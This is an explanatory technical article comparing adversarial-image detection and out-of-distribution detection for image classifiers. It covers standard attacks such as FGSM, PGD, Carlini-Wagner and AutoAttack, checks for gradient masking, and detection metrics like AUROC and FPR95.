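# Detecting adversarial images versus detecting out-of-distribution images in image classifiers

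## Adversarial images and out-of-distribution images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. A trained classifier usually does well on in-distribution images, which are new pictures from the same source as its training data. It has trouble with adversarial images and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered within a small distance limit so that the classifier gets it wrong. An OOD image comes from some other source and usually shows none of the classes on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it, or pass it to a person, instead of labelling it as a dish.

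A detector computes a score for an input and rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have built detectors for adversarial images and for OOD images, and they often test a single detector on both. Whether that makes sense depends on how much the two problems have in common.

### From an image to a label

To a network, a picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The next-to-last layer produces a vector of features, h(x), a compact description of the image x. The last layer turns the features into one number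 per class, the logit:

z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c

Here w_c and b_c are a weight vector and a bias that the network learned for class c. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c(x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The predicted label f(x) is the class with the largest probability.

This procedure cannot produce the answer "none of these". The ten probabilities are positive and sum to 1, so even when the image is a photograph of a house number, the classifier divides the total among classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck, and one class always gets the largest share. The design assumes that every test image comes from the same distribution as the training images, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Softmax also discards information that might have helped. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the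 differences between logits.

Softmax probabilities also tend to be lopsided. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that it turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If one logit exceeds nine equal rivals by 3, its class gets a probability of 0.69; if it exceeds them by 5, the class gets 0.94. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class had an average probability of 91%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% on photographs of scenes from another dataset, compared with the 10% that an even spread over the classes would give.

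### Two definitions

Defining an adversarial image requires a measure of how far an altered image x′ lies from the original x. The change is δ = x′ − x. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, max |δ_i|. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ as a vector, √(Σ δ_i²). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, as measured by the stated norm.

An attack budget is hard to interpret without its norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value in the same image by half the full range, or every value by about 2.3 steps.

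With y as the true class of x, the altered image x′ is adversarial for the classifier f when

f(x) = y,  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  and  f(x′) ≠ y.

This is close to the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They add that papers differ on the first condition, since some require only that the label change. Detection papers also differ in how they treat attacked images that fail to fool the classifier. *GIT* (2023), which presents a detector for several kinds of bad input, keeps these images and groups them with the correctly classified ones. Every version of the definition assumes that a change within ε leaves the true class unchanged, which is reasonable for an image of a cat at 8/255 but not at a budget large enough to replace the cat with a dog.

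*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines an in-distribution image as a draw from P, the distribution behind the training images, and an OOD image as a draw from a different distribution, Q. The detector has to tell which distribution an image came from. Most work on detection adds a condition about labels. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes that P and Q have no classes in common, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) states the same condition as Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅. This is called semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how the images look but keeps the classes, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats receives drawings of cats.

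Some authors define the term more broadly. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), test data are OOD whenever the joint distribution of images and labels differs from that of the training data, which includes covariate shift. Yang and colleagues list adversarial images as an example of covariate shift, so combining the two makes every adversarial image OOD by definition. Under the narrower definition, which Yang and colleagues describe as the mainstream one in detection research, a perturbed cat image is not OOD because it still shows a cat. The claim that adversarial images are OOD may therefore reflect only a choice of definition.

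Another difference is that whether an image is adversarial depends on the particular classifier, so a retrained network may label the same pixels correctly. An OOD image would stay OOD for any other network trained on the same data, because whether it is OOD depends on where it came from and on the training data.

### One classifier, four inputs

A CIFAR-10 classifier with a detector attached might receive a photograph of a cat from the CIFAR-10 test set or a photograph from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that researchers often use as the OOD source for CIFAR-10. Either photograph can be clean or slightly perturbed.

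| Input | Who or what produced it | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | A camera; same source as the training images | "Cat" |
| Perturbed cat | An attacker who altered the photograph to change the label | "Cat" or rejection |
| Clean street number | A camera; a different source | Rejection |
| Perturbed street number | An attacker who altered the photograph to get it past the detector | Rejection |

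Rejecting the clean cat image is a mistake. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts such rejections as errors, because otherwise a system that rejected every image would look perfectly safe.

The perturbed cat is the one input with two acceptable outputs. Tramèr counts the system as correct if it labels the clean cat correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every perturbed version within ε. Chen and colleagues are stricter about OOD detectors, which they argue should accept the perturbed cat because such a small perturbation changes neither what the picture shows nor the distribution it belongs to. In their tests, OOD detectors mostly did accept such images. To show the danger of wrongly rejecting an image, they describe an attacker who alters the image of a stop sign so that a car's OOD detector rejects it and the car doesn't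 stop. Rejecting a perturbed image is therefore acceptable only where someone can safely handle the rejected input. An attack detector can also be right to reject the perturbed cat while an OOD detector is right to accept it.

A person could read the digits in the clean street-number image, but the classifier has no labels for digits, so any label it chooses, such as "truck" or "cat", is equally wrong. Nobody designed the image to fool the classifier.

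An attacker gains little by changing only the street number's label, since the classifier will mislabel it anyway. The attacker also has to get the image past the OOD detector. In Chen and colleagues' example, a small perturbation gets a picture of a mailbox past the detector, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), whose survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* covers the overlap of the two fields, call such an input adversarial OOD and place it at the intersection of semantic and covariate shift.

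### Worst-case and average-case testing

The perturbed cat image still has a correct label, so a designer can either make the classifier robust enough to label it "cat" or detect the perturbation. The street number image has no correct label among the classifier's classes, so the designer has to reject it unless they add house numbers as a class.

The presence of an attacker changes the arithmetic of testing. The error rate under attack, as Tramèr defines it for a classifier without a detector, is

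E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ],

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. An image counts as an error if even one point within the budget gets a wrong label. The ordinary error rate of an OOD detector G, with G(x) = 1 for "accept" and G(x) = 0 for "reject", contains no maximum. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, it is

½ ( E over x from P of 1{G(x) = 0} + E over x from Q of 1{G(x) = 1} ).

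Testers can estimate the second quantity simply by running the detector on a few thousand images from each source and counting. The first quantity is a maximum, so they have to search for it, and random sampling is a poor way to do that. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An adversary searches for the failure directly. Testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so they run an attack and count the images it fails to break. A better attack might have broken some of those images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) therefore treats the result of any fixed attack as a surrogate for the true risk, informative only to the extent that the attack would find adversarial images where they exist.

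"Worst case" here applies to the perturbation, not the photograph. The standard evaluation takes the worst perturbation of each test image and then averages the results over all the images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that this average can hide inputs on which a defence is much weaker. It proposes an audit in which the auditor modifies or adds training samples to expose such inputs.

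A weak point of average-case testing for OOD detectors is the choice of Q. Testers cannot sample from everything a deployed classifier might be given, so they pick datasets, and their choice can decide the result. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *GIT* uses SVHN and two collections of object and scene photographs, TinyImageNet and LSUN; Liang and colleagues include synthetic noise. A low error rate on noise is little evidence of a low error rate on photographs. Liang and colleagues tested the simple detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel on one CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set so that the detector accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. It wrongly accepted 0.3% of the Gaussian noise images and 45.6% of the TinyImageNet photographs, which were shrunk to CIFAR-10 size.

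The division between the two styles of testing depends on who produced the input, and it doesn't hold for the perturbed street number. For that case, Chen and colleagues put a maximum over small perturbations inside both halves of the OOD formula, making it a worst-case test of the detector.

### Why researchers grouped the two together

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) classes both kinds of image as "abnormal samples", meaning samples far from the training distribution "statistically or adversarially". It notes that most earlier studies had tested detectors on only one kind. Its first reason for treating them together is that a softmax classifier can be highly confident and wrong on either.

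*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) also reported statistical evidence that adversarial images, taken as a set, follow a measurably different distribution from ordinary data. The test's results were less certain for smaller sets, and it could not identify which individual inputs were adversarial. Karunanayake and colleagues add practical reasons for grouping the two kinds of input: a self-driving car may encounter both, and one defence is simpler to build and maintain than two. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still groups them, describing adversarial examples as perhaps the most extreme form of distribution shift.

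*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* by Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) proposes a joint detector but also gives a good reason for caution. An anomaly usually means an input with very low probability under the overall distribution of natural data. An adversarial image need not be improbable in this sense, because the attacker changes a natural image as little as possible. Raghuram and colleagues hypothesise that an adversarial image is typical of its true class but unusual for its predicted class. If a classifier labels a perturbed image of a cat as a dog, the image would be typical of cats but unusual for dogs. An image of a street number is unusual for every CIFAR-10 class. On this view, a detector that measures only how unusual an image is overall could detect the street number and miss the cat, while one that compares the image with its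 predicted class might detect both.

The hypothesis is compatible with the statistical evidence. The images an attack program produces have their own distribution, which a test on a large set can detect even though each image lies within ε of an ordinary photograph. A tiny change in pixels can also be a large change inside the network. The last layer computes the label from the features alone, so any attack that flips the label must move the features across a boundary between classes, and a detector can look for that movement.

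### Scores and thresholds

However they differ in what they look for, detectors of both kinds share one form. A detector computes a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

if s(x) ≥ τ, accept x and output the label f(x);
if s(x) < τ, reject x.

In this version, a high score means a normal image. Others, including Raghuram and colleagues, use a high score to mean an abnormal image, which reverses the inequalities. The simplest score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest softmax probability. With the threshold τ at 0.8, the detector accepts an image whose top class has a probability of 0.94 and rejects one whose top class has a probability of 0.69.

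Raghuram and colleagues choose the detector's threshold from the false positive rate on natural inputs, which here means the share of clean images that the detector rejects. An operator who can tolerate a rate of 1% sets the threshold so that the detector rejects about 100 of 10,000 clean images. This step needs no adversarial or OOD images. A stricter threshold catches more abnormal images but also rejects more clean ones.

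Everything else depends on the choice of the score s, which is always a proxy for the property the detector is meant to identify. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that OOD detectors built on classifiers measure either the classifier's uncertainty or a distance between features, neither of which is the same as being OOD. For example, a blurred in-distribution photograph that could be a cat or a dog may get a low top probability, while an OOD object may get a high one if its features fall among those of trucks. Li and colleagues regard such errors as irreducible for these methods, and they found that larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

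*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates attackers who know only the classifier from attackers who also know the detector. The first group searches for an image that the classifier mislabels (f(x′) ≠ y), and that image may happen to set off the detector. The second group can search within the same perturbation budget for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts (f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≥ τ).

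## The attacks used to test classifiers and detectors

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so it depends on which attacks the testers try. Testers use the same attacks on detectors and count how many altered images each detector rejects. The standard attacks all build on a calculation short enough to do by hand for a linear classifier.

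### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has two classes and three input values. It computes the score w · x + b, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), and chooses class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. An image x from class A has a score of 0.6, which is its margin. Changing the image by δ changes the score by

w · δ = 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃,

and the attacker needs this to be below −0.6.

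Under an L∞ budget, each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The best attack therefore moves every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which gives δ = (−ε, +ε, −ε). The score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, and the label flips once ε exceeds 0.6/3.5 ≈ 0.171.

Under an L2 budget, changing one value leaves less for the others, so the attacker should spend most on the values with large weights. The shortest path to the boundary runs parallel to w:

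δ = −0.6 w / ‖w‖² = −0.6 w / 5.25 = (−0.229, 0.114, −0.057).

The best L2 change has length 0.6/2.29 = 0.262, and a slightly longer change in the same direction flips the label. The best L∞ change has an L2 length of 0.297, so it is not the best L2 change. The best L2 change is not the best L∞ change either, because it alters one value by 0.229, more than the best L∞ change alters any value.

An example with three inputs understates how much an L∞ attacker gains from a large image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if n weights have an average size of m, the best change within a budget of ε moves the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255, that is 96 times the average weight. Random changes of ±8/255 mostly cancel out. If the weights are all the same size, random changes typically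 move the score by less than twice the size of one weight.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight vector, but its gradient can take the place of one. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y(x), which is low when the true class y has a high probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises with each input value, and a single backward pass through the network computes it. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, also written FGS):

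x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For the linear classifier above, FGSM gives exactly (−ε, +ε, −ε). For a network it is an approximation, because the gradient is computed at x and may change direction before the step ends. FGSM was still effective against undefended networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it made one network mislabel 89.4% of the images at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

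That version is untargeted, since any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class, t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form of FGSM, which lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. In the L∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

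x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that resets any value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the total change to length ε. The attack starts at a random point within the budget. Testers often restart it from several such points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Without the random start, PGD becomes the basic iterative method (BIM), which is so similar that Carlini and colleagues see little use in running both.

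Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on networks that they had made robust through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial images generated during the process. They attacked each network with increasingly strong searches, and its accuracy fell each time. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 restarts of 100 steps.

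Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy a stronger set of attacks later reduced to 44.0%, but it failed badly for many other defences.

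### Finding the smallest change

Tests with FGSM and PGD set a perturbation budget, which limits how much the attack can change an image, and measure whether the attack succeeds within it. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack have no fixed budget, and tests with them measure how much the image had to change.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the L2 calculation from the linear example until the label changes. At each step, it replaces the network near the current image with a linear approximation and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, it needs smaller changes than FGSM to fool a classifier equally often.

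In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat the search as a trade-off between distance and success. Their L2 attack on a target class t solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

where g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

The function g is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. The constant c weights success against distance. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if c is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attack therefore tries a range of values of c and keeps the smallest successful change. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, it writes the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searches over v, which can take any value.

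Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on the softened output probabilities of another. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ sets how far the wrong class must lead. With κ = 0, the attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class barely leads. A larger κ produces images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. PGD often does the same, because it keeps raising the loss until its steps run out. A detector that rejects low-confidence images should therefore catch Carlini-Wagner images made with κ = 0 more easily than PGD images, so a good result on one attack is weak evidence about the other.

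A curve of accuracy against the budget ε connects the two ways of measuring robustness. An attack that finds the smallest change for each image produces the whole curve at once, because the robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε. PGD has to run again for each budget. For attacks without a budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance, since the success rate should always be 100%.

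### The attacker's goal and knowledge

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, so a successful targeted attack is stronger evidence of weakness, and resistance to untargeted attacks is stronger evidence of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Many of these classes are so similar that an untargeted attack could succeed by making a classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Dobermann, which would be little evidence of weakness.

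Targeted attacks can also work better than untargeted ones when any wrong label counts as success. Aiming at several classes in turn sends the search in different directions, some of which may work where an untargeted attack gets stuck. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested both approaches on a CIFAR-10 defence by Kim and Wang. An untargeted attack with five restarts reduced accuracy to 48.4%, while the same attack aimed at nine classes reduced it to 35.9%.

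All the attacks so far are white-box attacks, since they use the classifier's gradients. An attacker without access to the gradients can use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute network, attacking it, and hoping that the images also fool the real classifier. Its success depends on how similar the two networks are. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under seven-step PGD was 50.0% with white-box access, 64.2% when the images came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on clean images.

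In a query-based attack, the attacker sends the classifier many altered images and uses its outputs to choose the next ones. Some of these attacks need the class probabilities. The Boundary Attack needs only the label. It starts with a misclassified image and moves it along the decision boundary towards the original. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks need up to about 1,000 steps for an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, while query-based attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

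A white-box attacker could use any of these other methods, so white-box results should be the worst for the defender. If the system includes a detector, a white-box attacker must have access to the detector too, which leads to adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack and MultiTargeted

PGD requires the tester to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice of either can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, so that different researchers would run the same test.

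Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size so that early steps explore the whole permitted region and later steps refine the best image found. The step size starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the previous check and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

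The two versions use different losses. One maximises the cross-entropy, whose gradient is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

The gradient that the attack follows vanishes as p_y, the predicted probability of the true class, approaches 1. If the top logit exceeds the others by 5, multiplying every logit by 100 changes no label but increases the gap to 500. The other classes then have probabilities of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero and the attack stops making progress, although the classifier is no more robust than before.

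The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Any common factor in the logits cancels out. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The choice of loss can decide the outcome: a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR.

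The third attack, FAB, is a white-box search for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients; it makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them helps because they break different images. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang, the best single attack left 31.2% accuracy and the four together left 29.4%. Across 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

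Some researchers add MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues that runs PGD towards each wrong class t and maximises the margin z_t − z_y. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) uses Auto-PGD with 5 restarts of 100 steps for each of its two losses, followed by MultiTargeted with 10 restarts of 200 steps. The paper describes this as a mixture of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, but it omits AutoAttack's FAB and Square attacks, so all the attacks used depend on gradients.

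### Attacking a classifier with internal noise

Some classifiers add random noise to their internal calculations each time they process an image. The same image then produces a different gradient on every pass, and a step that raises the loss for one draw of the noise may lower it for the next. The attacker needs an image that is misclassified under noise that the classifier has yet to draw, so the quantity to maximise is the average loss over the noise u. Its gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

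∇ₓ E_u[L(x, y; u)] = E_u[∇ₓL(x, y; u)] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(x, y; uⱼ).

The attack draws the noise k times at every step, averages the k gradients, and then updates the image. Athalye and colleagues call this method Expectation over Transformation (EOT) because it was first used against random transformations of the image.

Averaging the gradient over several random draws makes an attack less likely to move a pixel the wrong way. Suppose the gradient for one pixel follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. An attack that uses the sign of a single draw moves that pixel the wrong way in 37% of its steps. If it uses the sign of an average of 20 draws, this falls to 7%.

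Two defences that rely on randomness failed against stronger attacks than their designers had used. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units in the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, combined 10 gradients at each, and cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. The other defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, while expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced it to 0%.

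Noise also makes successful attacks harder to count, because a classifier may label the same image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next. Athalye and colleagues also tested the pruning defence under a strict rule, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10%. Croce and Hein average the accuracy over five runs. For noisy classifiers, they compute each Auto-PGD step from 20 gradients and leave out FAB, which places images so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can restore the correct label.

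If an attack on a noisy classifier fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the noise at one value and trying again. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake.

### Gradient masking and how to check for it

Gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, occurs when a model's gradients point an attack in the wrong direction or stall it, making the model look more robust than it is. The adversarial images still exist, but following the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: operations with no usable gradient, randomness, and calculations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They found that seven of nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference relied on masking, and they broke six completely and one partly.

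Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, an operation that has no useful gradient. One attack gets around this by running the real network forwards to obtain its output, but substituting a smooth approximation of the encoding when it computes the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, whereas an earlier one had reduced it to 50%.

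Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs, which researchers now use as a checklist. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five checks for one defence:

| Check | Expected result | Reported accuracy or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do more damage | 1 step: 76.8%; 40 steps: 44.8% |
| Compare transfer with white-box attacks | White-box attacks do more damage | Transfer: 70.1%; white-box: 44.8% |
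| Remove the budget limit | Accuracy falls to 0% | 0% |
| Sample random points around images that PGD failed to break | No adversarial images | None in 100,000 points |
| Increase ε | Accuracy keeps falling | 8/255: 44.8%; 16/255: 26.6%; 32/255: 14.7%; 64/255: 8.1% |

The defence passed every check, yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 44.8% to 39.4%. The checks can expose a failed attack, but even when a defence passes them, a stronger attack may lower its accuracy below the PGD result.

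An attack's success rate should rise as testers add steps and restarts, then level off, so comparing only 1 with 40 is not enough to show where it levels off. If the attack still succeeds on more images when the steps are doubled, it has not converged. A large gain from extra restarts suggests that the loss surface is so uneven that most runs get stuck.

An L∞ budget of ε = 0.5 gives a particularly clear test of an attack. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change every value to 0.5 and turn every image into the same uniform grey square. With ten equally common classes, the classifier will then be right 10% of the time, even if its answers are random. Any higher accuracy shows that the attack missed a solution that requires no gradients. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Korshunova and colleagues found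 accuracy above chance at ε = 0.5 in bottleneck classifiers, where misleading gradients had weakened FGSM.

The checklist is less reliable for noisy classifiers. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence based on injected noise can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. One reason may be that noise also disrupts query-based attacks, which makes the comparison with them less informative. In the tests by Croce and Hein, a randomised CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and colleagues kept 78.6% accuracy under Square and 48.8% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD, the white-box attack, was far more effective, as the checklist requires, but Square was so weak here that the comparison provides little evidence about masking.

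*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a sixth check, that accuracy should not drop sharply between a reasonable one-step attack and a much stronger one. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, were far more accurate under FGSM than under AutoAttack. Adversarial Interpolation also kept some accuracy under PGD with no budget limit.

### What recent papers use

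AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 is now the usual test for CIFAR-10 defences. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) use it for all the robust accuracy figures in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* and call it the community standard. The public leaderboard RobustBench was already using it to score more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared.

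Older attacks are still used to compare many existing models with little compute. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models by combining their accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and found that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. This supports using the older attacks for broad comparisons, but it doesn't show that they would expose masking in a new defence. FGSM is also still used to generate adversarial images, as in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a paper on attacking and protecting image datasets.

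Resistance to FGSM alone no longer counts as evidence of robustness, because a model can resist its single step without resisting other changes of the same size. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large ε learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD. According to Carlini and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, and never meant it as a strong test of a defence.

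## How detection is measured

Researchers test a detector by giving it some images it should accept and some it should reject, then comparing the scores it gives the two groups. Papers on adversarial attacks and papers on OOD images summarise this comparison with the same few measures, but they often define those measures differently, so detectors with equal results can be very different.

### ROC curves and AUROC

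Every measure treats one kind of image as positive and the other as negative. Suppose attacked images are positive and a high score indicates an abnormal image. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked images the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images it flags. The false negative rate (FNR), which equals 1 − TPR, is the share of attacked images it misses.

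Five clean images might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five attacked images 0.35, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags four attacked images and one clean one, for a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. A threshold of 0.75 gives a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0%, and a threshold of 0.33 gives 100% and 40%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold.

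AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The ten images above form 25 pairs of one attacked and one clean image, and the attacked image scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random scores would give about 0.5. FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%.

A second curve plots precision, the share of flagged images that are positive, against the TPR, here called recall. The area under this curve is the AUPR. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of test images that are positive. A detector with random scores has an AUPR of about 50% if half the test images are positive and about 10% if one in ten is. AUPR also depends on which kind of image counts as positive, so OOD papers often report both AUPR-In, which treats in-distribution images as positive, and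 AUPR-Out, which treats OOD images as positive.

### Which images count as positive

FPR95 measures a different error depending on which images count as positive. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution images as positive, as does the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Papers on attacks usually count attacked images as positive. In *MEAD*, by Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), FPR95 is the share of clean images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of attacks.

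The two conventions for FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose the abnormality scores of in-distribution images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of OOD images follow a wider one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of the in-distribution images and 25% of the OOD images. Catching 95% of the OOD images requires lowering the threshold to −0.29, where the detector rejects 61% of the in-distribution images. The FPR95 is therefore 25% if in-distribution images are the positive class and 61% if OOD images are. The AUROC is 91% either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the score doesn't change the result of any pairwise comparison.

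Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some OOD papers treat in-distribution images as the positive class, some treat OOD images as positive, and some don't state which they use. The field's main benchmark has switched from the first convention to the second. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats in-distribution images as positive, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD images as positive.

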